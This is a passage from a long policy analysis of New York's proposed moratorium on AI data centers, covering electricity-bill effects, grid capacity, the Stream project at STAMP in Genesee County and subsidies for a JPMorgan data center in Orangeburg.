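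Hochul's own pause runs until the state submits its final environmental review and findings, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush to gas* (2026). Turner Lee and West, however, say it lasts up to a year.

The choice also affects how hard each side pushes to get the rules finished. Under a fixed one-year pause, developers who dislike the coming rules benefit if regulators haven't settled them when the year ends. If the pause lasts until the rules are ready, developers want regulators to finish, while people who want no data centers at all benefit from delay. A pause that ended with DEC's final report, or after two years at the latest, would limit both problems. Lawmakers could make that change in a chapter amendment, and Hochul was still negotiating over the broader legislation in July, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap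 for data center fight* (2026). But Hochul has preferred a narrower pause and may not want to lengthen this one.

### Whether the state would use the time well

Turner Lee and West accept that a pause can give a community time to negotiate benefits or decide whether it wants a data center. But they object that a pause alone may quiet protests temporarily without addressing their causes. They argue that for a moratorium to work, governments must also gather data, make companies' plans more transparent, and get lawmakers, developers and residents to cooperate. They want auditing or reporting requirements and binding protections for ratepayers, and they warn against broad long-term bans.

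Garofalo and Adelson would probably agree with most of this, except perhaps the optimism about cooperation. Their main disagreement with Turner Lee and West is over whether a state can do the work without stopping permits. Turner Lee and West consider a moratorium one option among several, while Garofalo and Adelson consider it necessary because they believe the industry will not voluntarily give the state time to do the work.

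The industry has offered more than Garofalo and Adelson suggest. Major AI companies have backed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", and Klaus and MacCarthy think the pledge and separate state rates are together a workable way to protect other customers. They add that states still have to make the pledge enforceable, and the lack of enforceability is a serious gap if a company changes its plans.

In Pennsylvania, Gov. Josh Shapiro has offered faster permits, tax incentives and coordinated state help to developers who meet a set of standards. The state House voted 134 to 68 in June to write the standards into law, but the Senate did not act, according to Truth on the Market. Developers who do not need these rewards can ignore the standards unless they become mandatory.

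Turner Lee and West discuss Hochul's order rather than the bill, but the bill meets their criteria fairly well. It would require a public account of the industry's power and water use, yearly independent checks on renewable energy, and audited annual reports on the host-community money. Communities could say which benefits they preferred. Most of this oversight would continue after the moratorium ended, although some of it would start after permits had resumed.

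The review under Hochul's order is an early sign of how the state might use a pause. The Public Service Commission allowed 30 days for comments on its draft scope and planned no public hearings at that stage. According to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026), Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators asked on 16 October for 120 days and five hearings. They cited the bill, but it sets those requirements for DEC's draft report and has no separate scoping stage. The commission extended the deadline by two weeks, to the day after the November election, according to readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026), a release from groups that wanted more time.

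The same groups overstated the problem when they complained that the scope covered only the grid and left out most public concerns, including noise and water. The draft lists surface water and groundwater, noise, farmland and public health among its subjects, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York data center review will examine utility costs, water and neighborhood impacts* (2026).

In November, 24 groups made a better objection in a letter, which readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026) summarizes. The commission is reviewing changes to how large users connect to the grid, so it might study noise or water only as side effects of those changes, not as effects of data centers generally. The groups also asked that DEC have a defined role, because it has expertise on air and water that the commission lacks. The bill would put DEC in charge and tell it what to study.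 That is a good reason to want DEC's report, even for someone who sees no need to stop permits in the meantime.

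## Who pays for the power: the queue of proposed data centers

On 13 July dozens of groups wrote to Hochul urging her to sign the bill, and called the risk of "skyrocketing electric bills" particularly troubling (Food & Water Watch, 2026). Higher bills are supporters' best argument for a statewide law, because a household could pay for a data center 200 miles away that its own town board has no power over. How much the household would pay depends on how many of the proposed data centers developers build and what the state charges them.

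### How long the queue is

Supporters and officials give different totals for the interconnection queue. Gonzalez's June release counted 28 large data centers and 9,682 megawatts. Hochul's July order put data center requests at nearly 12,000 megawatts as of May, including more than 8,000 that arrived in 2025, according to Linklaters (2026). NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026) lists 51 projects and 12,670 megawatts on 1 May, but that total also includes other large customers, such as chip factories and hydrogen plants.

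Those other customers explain most of the difference. If Gonzalez's count and NYISO's date from about the same time, 23 of the 51 projects, totaling roughly 3,000 megawatts, are not data centers. In February the New York Public Service Commission reported 11.9 gigawatts in the queue and 8.3 gigawatts of new requests in 2025, both for large customers of all kinds. Hochul's order seems to have mistakenly repeated these numbers as if they were all for data centers.

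Some supporters have done the same. The July letter, like Kelles, compares the data centers' power use to double that of all New York households. That is roughly right for the whole queue, but the figure for Gonzalez's 28 data centers is closer to one and a half times household use.

The mid-sized data centers missing from the queue can be fairly large. *Large Load FERC Show Cause Order* (Gilbraith and Stuart, NYISO, 2026) explains that projects on lines of 115 kilovolts or above must enter the queue if they exceed 10 megawatts, but projects on lower-voltage lines must enter only if they reach 80 megawatts.

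### How much of it developers will build

Developers will probably never build most of the projects in the queue. About 500 megawatts of large loads, mostly cryptocurrency miners, have started operating in New York in the past decade, according to the *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) by NYISO MMU, the independent monitor of the state's power market. Some requests are speculative, and some developers ask for power at several sites when they intend to build at one. On 1 May only one of the 51 projects was under construction, and 33 had not finished NYISO's first study.

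NYISO expects at most about 2,880 megawatts, or 23 percent, of the queue to be operating by 2040. In July 2025 the queue held 6,055 megawatts, and NYISO expected 2,500 to 4,000 of them to be operating by 2035. The queue has since doubled but the forecast has not grown, so NYISO evidently does not expect data centers to increase in proportion to requests.

Still, 2,880 megawatts is almost six times the amount added in the past decade and about 9 percent of the state's peak demand. It is a better basis for debate than 12 gigawatts, and it is large enough to affect electricity bills.

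### How a data center changes other people's bills

A household's electricity bill covers both power plants and wires. The utility, or another supplier, buys electricity on the wholesale market at a price that changes through the day. It also buys capacity, which is a plant owner's promise that the plant will be available when demand peaks. The wires cost about the same no matter how much electricity they carry, and the Public Service Commission sets rates that let the utility recover that cost plus a return on its investment.

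Suppose a utility's existing customers use 1 million megawatt-hours a year and pay $130 million a year for the wires. A data center then opens and uses 250,000 megawatt-hours a year, a steady load of about 29 megawatts. One existing customer is a household that uses 7 megawatt-hours a year, about the New York average.

At first the household's bill goes down. The wires are already there, and the data center pays $10 million a year toward them. The existing customers now owe $120 million, so they save $10 per megawatt-hour, or $70 a year for the household.

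But the utility also has to reinforce a transmission line and a substation that everyone shares. This costs $5 million a year, which the utility collects from all customers in proportion to the electricity they use. The data center uses a fifth of the total and pays $1 million. The existing customers pay the other $4 million, which adds $28 to the household's bill. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026), a review of how utilities charge such customers, identifies this pooling as the main way costs shift to other customers. It adds that average rates can still fall if the upgrades are modest and the new customer puts more of the grid's existing capacity to use.

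The data center also makes power more expensive. The grid operator runs the cheapest plants first and adds more expensive ones as demand grows, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price that all of them receive. If that price rises by $8 per megawatt-hour, the existing customers pay $8 million more in total, including $56 from the household, and most of that goes to plants that were already running. Capacity prices can rise similarly when peak demand grows faster than the supply of plants.

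After five years the data center closes. The price of power falls back, but the utility still has to pay for the reinforced line and substation, now without the data center's contribution. Existing customers now owe $135 million for the wires, so the household pays $35 a year more than before the data center came.

| Change | All existing customers, per year | One household, per year |
|---|---|---|
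| Data center helps pay for existing wires | −$10 million | −$70 |
| Shared grid upgrades | +$4 million | +$28 |
| Higher wholesale price | +$8 million | +$56 |
| Total while the data center is open | +$2 million | +$14 |
| Total after it closes | +$5 million | +$35 |

These numbers are invented, and small changes can reverse the result. If the wholesale price rose by $5 instead of $8, the household would save $7 a year while the data center was open. Also, only customers of the data center's own utility share the $10 million, while the higher price can affect everyone who buys from the same wholesale market.

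A proposed data center can raise costs even if it never opens. The market monitoring unit for NYISO, the state's grid operator, warns that if NYISO plans for speculative projects, it may keep old plants open or contract for new ones outside the normal market, at ratepayers' expense.

### Retail rates up to 2024

Data centers do not seem to have raised average retail electricity rates in the United States before 2025. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared the states from 2019 to 2024. Prices fell after inflation in the states where electricity use grew most, and generally rose in states where it shrank, according to the American Public Power Association. But this is only a correlation, and companies may prefer to build where power is cheap.

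Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to get around this problem in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* They needed something that attracted data centers to a state but did not itself affect electricity prices, and they used the miles of interstate highway in a 1947 federal plan. Companies laid much of the country's fiber-optic cable along those highways, and data centers need fiber. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from electric utilities.

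By this method, every 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 percent. Capacity grew 160 percent in the average customer's state between 2019 and 2024, which implies a price cut of about 6 percent.

I would be wary of the exact figure, but the direction is believable.

The highway plan predicts data center growth only weakly. It scores 7.8 on a test where economists usually want at least 10, although the study also uses a method that allows for this. A bigger worry is that states with a lot of highway differ in other ways. Texas, for example, has long interstates but also cheap gas and wind. The study controls for population and economic output, and the result holds after also controlling for new power plants by type, but these controls cannot rule out every such difference.

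By contrast, a working paper from Georgia Tech found a small average increase in rates after the first data center arrived in a county, according to the consulting firm E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026). The paper covers only some US counties, and E3 thinks the question needs more work.

This research weakens one of the supporters' examples. Gonzalez's release on the New York State Senate site says utility bills have gone up for residents near data centers in Virginia and Georgia. But bills went up almost everywhere between 2019 and 2024. Data centers use more than 20 percent of Virginia's electricity, yet Watten and colleagues found that its rates rose about as much as the average state's over that period.

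But the coming years may not be as good. *AI for AI* (2026), a paper on building power plants for data centers, objects that the Berkeley study covers a period of modest growth and spare capacity, so it reveals little about wholesale and capacity prices once supply is tight. Watten and colleagues similarly warn that their own result depends on the grid adding capacity affordably. Gas turbine backlogs and transformer shortages could reverse it.

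### Capacity prices since 2025

Supply has already tightened in PJM, the grid that borders New York and serves 13 states and Washington, DC. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reports that the price PJM pays for capacity at auction rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, and has been at least $325 in the three auctions since.

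Joseph Bowring, whose firm independently monitors PJM's market, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction, and for $29.4 billion over the last four auctions. Carrier Management (2026) reports that data centers raised the cost of the July auction by more than 60 percent, which is the same estimate measured against the roughly $10.1 billion the auction would have cost without them. PJM serves about 67 million people, so the $6.3 billion comes to about $94 per person for the year, although businesses pay much of it.

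Any such estimate requires guessing what power plants would have offered in a market with fewer data centers. But PJM's own figures support the general conclusion. PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts of growth in its peak forecast for 2027/28 to data centers. Techstrong IT reported that the July price would have been $554.72 without a cap that Pennsylvania's governor won in a settlement.

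PJM's customers are paying for data centers that don't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in costs to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that was for unbuilt ones, Utility Dive reported. New York is less exposed to this problem because it buys capacity for the coming season or month, not years ahead.

None of this contradicts the studies of retail rates, because their data ended before the first high capacity price took effect in June 2025. Comparing states would also be a poor way to detect the effect of capacity prices on bills, because a data center in Virginia can raise capacity prices in Pennsylvania as well. If both states' bills rise together, the comparison shows no difference. Watten and colleagues found no significant effects on neighboring states, but they describe that test as quite weak.

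### What New York could expect

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled what would happen if developers built all 371 data centers announced in Texas, totaling 38.9 gigawatts, by 2030. In their model, household electricity costs for May through October rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $10 a month for a household using 600 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase, and charges for new transmission caused the rest.

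Even if most of the queue is never built, the data centers that are built could still raise electricity prices. In the model, the wholesale part of the increase was 0.67 cents with only a quarter of the announced data centers, compared with 1.12 cents with all of them. That quarter equals about 11 percent of Texas's summer peak, close to the 9 percent that NYISO's forecast implies for New York. The price increases in cents don't carry over to New York, because Texas has different power plants and no capacity market.

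In the model, building gas plants beside the data centers cut the total increase to 0.92 cents. Building them would be difficult in New York, where state regulators have blocked new gas plants since 2021, according to City Journal. Other supply has been slow to arrive. Since 2019, plants with 4.4 gigawatts of capacity have closed and only 2.9 gigawatts have been added. NYISO reports that more than 100 clean energy projects have completed its connection process in that time, but only 14 are under construction. In this respect, New York today looks more like PJM than like the country as a whole before 2025, so the supporters' fear about bills is reasonable.

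It is less clear that a one-year pause would help. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which follows US counties from 2010 to 2024, finds that generating capacity responds about three years after the first data center arrives. A year's delay would narrow that gap only if somebody built power plants in the meantime. Investors might instead wait to see whether the data centers were coming. The State of New Jersey already lists uncertainty about data center growth among the reasons investors are avoiding new plants in PJM.

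### The 43 percent rise

The July letter says New York's residential rates rose 43 percent between 2020 and 2025. It claims only that data centers would worsen this trend, but readers could easily take the number as evidence that data centers caused it.

Data centers can't have caused much of the 43 percent rise in electricity prices. The 500 megawatts of large loads added over a whole decade equal less than 2 percent of the state's peak demand, and most of them were cryptocurrency miners. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so the increase in electricity prices after inflation was closer to 15 percent. In *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*, Earthjustice greatly overstates the increase by saying New Yorkers are "already paying triple for energy from previous years", which would be a 200 percent rise.

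City Journal blames state policy instead, and says the 2019 climate law accounts for 5 to 10 percent of monthly bills. Even if all of that was added after 2020, it would explain only a sixth to a third of the 43 percent increase. Blocked gas plants, which the magazine also criticizes, may explain some of the rest. NYISO also reports noticeably higher costs at peak times since a state pollution rule led some old plants to shut down.

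### What "beneficiary pays" leaves out

Critics of the bill argue that New York already protects its ratepayers. City Journal points out that under the state's "beneficiary pays" rule, new customers pay for the grid upgrades that directly benefit them. The New York Public Service Commission traces the principle to a 2010 Con Edison rate order, and state regulations require customers to pay the installation costs of new facilities. A data center that needs its own substation would normally have to pay for it.

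The rule works less well farther from the site. NYISO studies how a large new customer would affect the high-voltage grid, but the study does not require anyone to make upgrades or assess whether the state would have enough power plants if several data centers arrived together. The developer and the local utility then negotiate their own agreement. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, ordered NYISO to defend or change its rules. One of FERC's concerns was that large customers might not pay for all the network upgrades they cause, according to Gilbraith and Stuart.

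FERC also objected that New York has no standard agreement to protect other customers if a data center uses less power than expected or never opens. Such an agreement would make the data center's supplier pay a minimum amount toward the transmission system in either case. Hochul's order asks agencies to consider a fund that could include similar protection, according to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*.

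The biggest gap in "beneficiary pays" is that it does not cover increases in the price of power itself. A data center can pay for every wire it needs and still raise the wholesale and capacity prices that everyone else pays. If the Texas model is even roughly right, these increases are most of the cost to households.

New York has solved a small version of this problem before. Some upstate towns run their own electric utilities and get a fixed amount of cheap hydropower from the state. When a town uses more than its share, it has to buy the extra power at a higher price, and all its customers split the cost. In 2018, amid concern that cryptocurrency miners and data centers would drive up local bills, the commission let these utilities charge such customers separately.

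That was relatively easy because a town knows what its extra power cost. In a statewide market, somebody has to estimate what the price would have been without the data centers, as Bowring does for PJM. The bill's yearly adjustment would need such an estimate, and data center owners would have good reason to dispute it.

Another approach is to make new data centers find their own capacity. Bowring has proposed a separate auction for them, and *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (2026) models a similar rule in PJM. The rule lets regulators keep a capped price for existing customers, but it can draw new power plants away from a neighboring market that is also short of capacity. The neighbor in the model approximates New York, so New Yorkers could pay for PJM's data centers even if their own state approved none.

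The state can adopt any of these remedies without stopping permits, but not quickly. The commission's staff has until 12 February 2027 to publish proposals on connecting large customers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), and new rates would take longer still.

### The climate law and the reliability of the grid

The 2019 climate law requires New York's electricity to be emissions-free by 2040. NYISO estimates that full compliance would take more than 100 gigawatts of new resources by 2044, compared with 10 to 30 gigawatts if the state stopped adding plants to meet the law. The state is behind schedule even without many new data centers. It missed a January 2024 deadline for the law's main regulations, and this year's budget gave it four more years.

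Data centers would make the target harder to reach. If those in NYISO's forecast used an average of 70 percent of their 2,880-megawatt peak, they would need about 2,000 megawatts around the clock. Meeting that demand from solar alone would take more than 13,000 megawatts of panels, assuming they average 15 percent of their rated output. New Yorkers have added nearly 6,000 megawatts of rooftop and community solar since 2019.

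The July letter predicts a "huge and costly expansion" of gas pipelines and power plants. New gas plants would be the obvious way to limit the effect on bills, as in the Texas model, but they would conflict with the climate law unless they closed or switched fuel by 2040. A pause would postpone that choice, but it would do less for the climate if the data centers were built in Pennsylvania instead and ran on gas there.

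Reliability is a more immediate concern. NYISO puts the state's spare summer capacity at 417 megawatts, down from 2,227 within the past decade. The 635-megawatt project near Massena alone could use all of it. However, the worst shortages NYISO foresees are in New York City and on Long Island, mainly because of old plants closing and ordinary growth in demand. Most of the disputed data center proposals are upstate.

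Developers could reduce the risk by using less power when the grid is under strain, but most of those in the queue have told NYISO they do not plan to do so or to build their own generation. Gilbraith and Stuart describe a rule that NYISO proposed in July for customers of 50 megawatts or more. If a data center would leave the grid short of supply or transmission, it could connect before the problem was fixed only if it agreed to stop drawing power whenever the wholesale price rose above $200 per megawatt-hour.

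The NYISO MMU also suggests that NYISO calculate how much inflexible demand each part of the grid can take before it becomes unreliable. State and local authorities could then limit new connections where there is no room for more. No formal process currently warns them when a data center they are about to approve would put the grid at risk. The bill's moratorium, by contrast, would treat a flexible data center beside an underused power line the same as an inflexible one in a crowded part of the grid.

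## Genesee County's proposed data center and the economic-development objection

Stream U.S. Data Centers, a Dallas developer, wants to build a 500-megawatt data center in the rural town of Alabama, New York, between Buffalo and Rochester. It would cost about $19.4 billion and stand in the Science and Technology Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP), a 1,250-acre industrial park. The Genesee County Economic Development Center (GCEDC), the county's industrial development agency, is developing the park, which borders the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's reservation and lies near a wildlife refuge.

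The day before the Legislature passed the bill, GCEDC's president, Mark Masse, said the project could have "shovels in the ground in a matter of weeks" if local governments approved it. Stopping it at that stage would be "an egregious infringement on our local decision-making rights", he said in a statement that Rivers printed in *State Legislature expected to pass moratorium on new data centers* (2026). GCEDC expects the data center to bring local governments about $700 million over 30 years. The Lexington Institute's *Gov. Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Veto Deliberations*, which urges a veto, uses the project as its main example of what New York would lose.

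### How the project grew

In March 2025, GCEDC's board approved incentives for a much smaller version, a $6.3 billion, 900,000-square-foot building with 122 permanent jobs, according to the agency's release in *GENESEE COUNTY/GCEDC Board approves $6.3 billion Data Center in Alabama* (Video News Service, 2025). In July, the Nation and the Sierra Club sued GCEDC, arguing that its approvals were legally flawed. GCEDC withdrew the approvals in September, and the plaintiffs dropped the suit but kept the right to sue again. The Nation gives this history in a statement published in *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (Global Justice Ecology Project, 2026).

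In December Stream proposed a new plan for 2.2 million square feet in three buildings. The project would use 83 percent of the power available at STAMP, according to Investigative Post's *STAMP data center could jack up power bills* (2025). The planned investment has tripled, but the number of permanent jobs has risen only from 122 to 125.

Two estimates of the construction jobs probably describe the same work. Rivers reports 1,200 workers over five years, which is 6,000 job-years, and GRE, a Rochester business-promotion group, advertises more than 6,000 jobs. Construction must account for most of the $1.3 billion in wages that the Lexington Institute cites, because the 125 permanent workers would earn only $375 million over 30 years at $100,000 each, the middle of the salary range GCEDC gave in 2025.

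### Where the $700 million comes from

GCEDC officials described the main sources of revenue in February (Rivers, *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers 'generational revenue' for Genesee County*, 2026). Stream would pay $285 million over 30 years to the county, the town and the local school district. The county and the state would split about $18 million a year in sales tax on Stream's electricity. GCEDC would collect a fee of 0.75 percent of the development cost, which was about $83 million when Stream planned to spend a little over $11 billion. At $19.4 billion, the fee would be about $146 million.

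| Source | Over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Payments to the county, town and school district | $285 million |
| Half of the sales tax on electricity, at $9 million a year | $270 million |
| GCEDC's fee | $146 million |
| Total | $701 million |

The total is so close to $700 million that GCEDC probably calculated it this way. Without the fee, which goes to GCEDC and not to a local government, the total would be $555 million. Masse said the fee would help extend public water in the county and build infrastructure at GCEDC's other business parks. According to Finger Lakes Public Radio's *What happens when data centers become obsolete?* (2026), county legislature chair Christian Yunker told Hochul in July that a water shortage had stalled business expansion and left some rural districts dry. He said the necessary improvements would cost $500 million to $600 million.

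The $700 million figure leaves out the cost of the tax breaks. Stream wants exemptions from about $716 million each in local and state sales tax, and $31 million in mortgage tax. Together they come to $1.46 billion, or $11.7 million per permanent job. *We know a lot about bad tax breaks in Western New York*, by the Buffalo research group PPG, suggests this may be the most expensive subsidy package in US history. That could only be true per job, since New York has offered the chipmaker Micron up to $5.5 billion.

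The local sales tax exemption alone is slightly larger than everything GCEDC expects the project to bring in. If Stream would build at STAMP without the exemption, perhaps because the site already has power and water connections, the county would give up more than the project returns. But if Stream would otherwise go elsewhere, the county could never have collected that tax, so the exemption would not cost it money.

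The terms have also worsened for taxpayers since February. As the planned investment has grown, the tax breaks have roughly doubled from $744 million and GCEDC's fee has increased, but the payments to the county, town and school district have stayed at about $285 million.

### What a year's delay would cost the county

Suppose GCEDC collects its $146 million fee at the start, and the other $555 million arrives in equal payments of $18.5 million a year. At 4 percent interest, that income is worth about $466 million today. If all of it arrives a year later, it is worth about $448 million, so the delay costs the county and GCEDC about $18 million.

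If Stream gives up on the project, the $466 million would be lost, minus whatever another tenant would bring. A pause that raised the chance of this by 4 percentage points would add as much expected loss as the delay itself. The strength of the county's objection therefore depends mostly on whether Stream would wait out the pause.

There are good signs that it would. Stream returned within about three months of losing its approvals in 2025, with a plan more than twice as large. Ashley reported in *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* (2026) that the day after Hochul signed her order, the head of Plug Power, a hydrogen company that once planned a factory at STAMP, said the company would go ahead with selling its land there to Stream for $142 million. Two weeks later, Yunker told Hochul that the county hoped to keep negotiating.

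But Stream had hoped to open the first part of the data center in 2027, and customers who need computing power soon may not wait. Another tenant might be hard to find, since STAMP has struggled to attract companies despite a state investment of $100 million. If one did take the site, its taxes and jobs would offset part of the county's loss. A factory might well employ more people than the data center, but it would need enough power, and Stream's project would leave only 17 percent of the park's supply for everyone else.

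### The Nation's land and the wildlife refuge

The Tonawanda Seneca Nation objects to STAMP as a whole and to the data center in particular. Its Council of Chiefs argues that building the park violates the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, which protects the Haudenosaunee nations' "free use and enjoyment" of their lands. The park is upstream of the Big Woods, a forest on the reservation, and Stream's new plan would put the data center closer to the forest than the original plan would have.

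Citizens of the Nation hunt there and gather food and medicinal plants. Investigative Post's *Data center deal wrong on so many levels* (2026), an opinion column, describes their fear that constant noise and other disturbances would interfere with these activities. The treaty argument is harder to judge because the data center would stand outside the reservation. A court would have to decide whether noise or pollution from neighboring land can violate a right to enjoy one's own land. The 2025 suit ended before any court ruled on its claims.

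The noise limits give a way to judge part of the harm. Bradley Wells, a Stream manager, told reporters that the site would stay within 65 decibels by day and 45 at night, measured at Stream's property line. He compared these levels to a conversation in a room and a quiet office. Because decibels are logarithmic, the night limit is a hundredth of the daytime limit in sound power. The night limit is harder to meet because a data center produces heat all night, and slowing the fans enough on a warm night could be difficult. Stream might have to design its cooling around that limit.

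Distance reduces noise, but the zoning at STAMP requires a data center to be only 50 feet from the side and rear property lines, according to the Town of Alabama's *Data Center Questions* (2026). Masse said in June that early findings showed noise within local limits, although up to three studies were still under way. Those limits are a poor guide to whether the noise will disturb deer or nesting birds, which is a greater concern in the Big Woods and the refuge than whether it interferes with conversation.

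The data center would directly remove fairly little habitat, since it would occupy 90 acres of the park. Masse expects "minimal displacement of wildlife". Opponents see the site as part of a larger natural area. At hearings on the 2025 plan, one resident called it "one of the few natural areas remaining in this region of the state", according to The Batavian's *data centers*. Building on 90 acres would not destroy that area, but the park is many times that size and other factories could follow.

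### Water, air and electricity

The objection about water use is weaker. Stream plans a closed-loop cooling system, and Wells said the data center would need "very minimal water". A campaign page, NY Renews' *Tell NYSDEC to take lead agency status for Project Double Reed* (2025), puts the wastewater at 20,000 gallons a day, about what 100 homes produce.

Wastewater disposal is a more serious question. STAMP would send its wastewater to the sewage plant in the village of Oakfield. Lynne Johnson, who chairs the legislature in neighboring Orleans County, does not want any of it in Oak Orchard Creek, which draws many fishing tourists. Masse said the plant would get an upgrade to treat phosphorus, which feeds algae.

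The backup power now looks much cleaner than the diesel generators proposed near Massena. NY Renews had objected to diesel storage at STAMP, but by June Masse was describing one propane generator for each of the three buildings. These generators could not run 500 megawatts of servers, so they would presumably power only lights, controls and safety systems during a blackout. Generator tests would therefore produce much less exhaust and noise.

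Masse was too confident when he said it was "already established" that the data center would not affect residential electricity bills. The Lexington Institute reports $268 million in electrical infrastructure improvements, and Stream has pledged to invest in the local grid, but such payments do not cover any rise in the wholesale price of electricity. The data center alone would use more than all of the state's spare summer capacity.

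The data center would affect the grid well beyond Genesee County. Rachel Barnhart, a Monroe County legislator who opposes the project, writes in *Let's Talk About STAMP* that the utility RG&E needs new equipment at a substation 35 miles away to keep voltage stable. GCEDC is paying the $4.3 million cost, so in this case it will not be passed on to other customers.

### Who reviews the project

New York requires a "lead agency" to run an environmental review before public agencies approve a project like this one. GCEDC is the lead agency, and it gets its $146 million fee only if the project goes ahead. One resident, Arthur Barnes, told Rivers this was "like the fox guarding the hen house". Orleans County and the Nation's allies wanted DEC to lead the review instead.

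In Orleans Hub's *GCEDC says Orleans opposition to data center review based on 'sour grapes'*, GCEDC responded to Orleans County's objection by attributing it to the county's failure to land a large project of its own and its earlier defeats in court. The agency also corrected Johnson's claim that taxpayers had spent almost $500 million on STAMP, since most of that money was private. Neither reply addressed the conflict of interest. Industrial development agencies normally earn fees from the projects they help, but few fees are this large.

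The existing review's age is another problem. The Town of Alabama's *Findings Statement Project Evaluation Form* (2026) compares Stream's plan with a generic environmental impact statement that the town and GCEDC have relied on since 2012, with findings amended in 2017. That statement covered a high-tech manufacturing park, years before developers proposed 500-megawatt AI data centers. It may still be adequate on roads or wetlands, but the effects of this much cooling equipment beside the Big Woods deserve a new study.

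DEC asked GCEDC for a new impact study at least six months before Hochul's order, and GCEDC refused, according to a release from the Nation's allies published by Orleans Hub as *Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca respond to NY moratorium on data centers* (2026). The allies want GCEDC to do the study during the pause. A careful study would also help the county by making the approvals easier to defend if the Nation and the Sierra Club sued again.

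The Sierra Club has already submitted written comments that could help it bring a lawsuit. The group sent GCEDC comments on the environmental review and the tax breaks in April, and later sent more to the town's planning board, according to the Town of Alabama's *Q and A Appendix* (2026).

Masse's complaint about local decision-making is therefore only partly convincing. A state pause would override a county that wants the project, but the Nation and Orleans County, which have no vote at GCEDC, would also live with the project's effects. Many local residents oppose it too. About 300 people came to a hearing in Alabama on 19 March that ran past midnight, and all but two speakers opposed the project, according to campaigners in NY Renews' *April 8 Update and Call to Action*. Opponents of a project are more likely to attend a hearing, so this turnout does not show what most of the county thinks.

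### Whether the state has stopped it

Hochul's 14 July order has already stopped the project for now. It pauses only discretionary permits, which DEC can refuse after weighing a project's effects. Projects are exempt if DEC had declared their applications complete before Hochul signed the order, as PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026) explains. The Nation's allies say Stream's applications were still incomplete at that point.

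The state's review rules support them. DEC generally cannot declare an application complete until the lead agency has either decided that the project needs no full impact study or accepted a draft of one. GCEDC apparently had done neither. Finger Lakes Public Radio also reported that the project lacked its required permits, which were now on hold. The headline of Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers* suggests that the project is an exception to the state's ban, but no exemption in the order clearly applies to it.

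The order casts doubt on Masse's prediction that construction could start within weeks. He mentioned only local approvals, but Stream still needed DEC's permits six weeks later. On 13 July, more than 30 state legislators asked DEC to withhold the permits until the project met environmental and cultural review requirements, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026).

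The bill would also stop the project, because Stream plans far more than 20 megawatts and has not started construction. But it would add less delay than the county's objection implies. Hochul expects her pause to last about a year, until roughly July 2027. If she signed the bill on 20 December 2026, its pause would end in December 2027, about five months after hers. By the earlier calculation, those extra months would cost the county and GCEDC about $7.5 million, unless they led Stream to abandon the project.

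The bill's permanent rules might matter more. Stream would have to pay for a host-community program in the town of Alabama, which could bring the town money that GCEDC has not counted. The Nation would not automatically share in that money because it is not a city, town or village. However, DEC's statewide report would have to cover the effects on the Nation.

Hochul's position on taxes could threaten the project more than either pause. After a July meeting with local leaders, she said that the project was "not ready to go" and that the pause would allow time to reconsider its size and benefits. She called the tax breaks inappropriate. She wants to repeal sales tax exemptions for data centers, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). If the repeal covered exemptions granted by industrial development agencies, Stream could owe $1.43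 billion more, about 7 percent of its planned investment. Half of that would go to local governments if Stream still built the data center.

Neither pause prevents GCEDC from voting on the tax breaks or the town from approving the site plan. The planning board was reviewing the plan in May, but the Nation said on 11 November that no votes had yet taken place. Some of the delay is therefore local. The land sale must close by March 2027, when the state's permits will probably still be on hold. If Stream buys the land anyway, it will risk $142 million on a project that may not survive the wait.

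## JPMorgan's data center in Orangeburg: jobs and subsidies

A public agency in Rockland County approved up to $77 million in tax breaks for a JPMorgan Chase data center that would create one permanent job, according to Reinvent Albany's *NY Taxpayers Spend $77M for One JP Morgan Data Center Job* (2026). The group, which monitors state government and opposes corporate subsidies, calls this by far the largest subsidy per job ever recorded in the United States. The data center is a second building on the bank's campus in Orangeburg, a suburb about 20 miles from Midtown Manhattan.

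The moratorium bill would not have stopped this deal, because it does not change local tax breaks. But opponents of a pause often argue that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue, and Orangeburg is a good case for checking how much of each a community gets.

### Where the $77 million comes from

The Rockland County Industrial Development Agency exempted JPMorgan from up to $76,715,000 in sales tax on $916 million of computers and equipment, according to agency records. That amount is the county's full 8.375 percent sales tax on everything the bank planned to buy. Steven Porath, who runs the agency, said in News 12's *Rockland IDA defends tax incentives for county data centers* (2026) that the county's data center exemptions run over 20 years and that companies get the full amount only if they buy that much.

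The state and the county each give up 4 percent, or about $36.6 million, and the rest would have gone to regional transit. State law lets a local agency waive the state's share without asking the Legislature or the governor.

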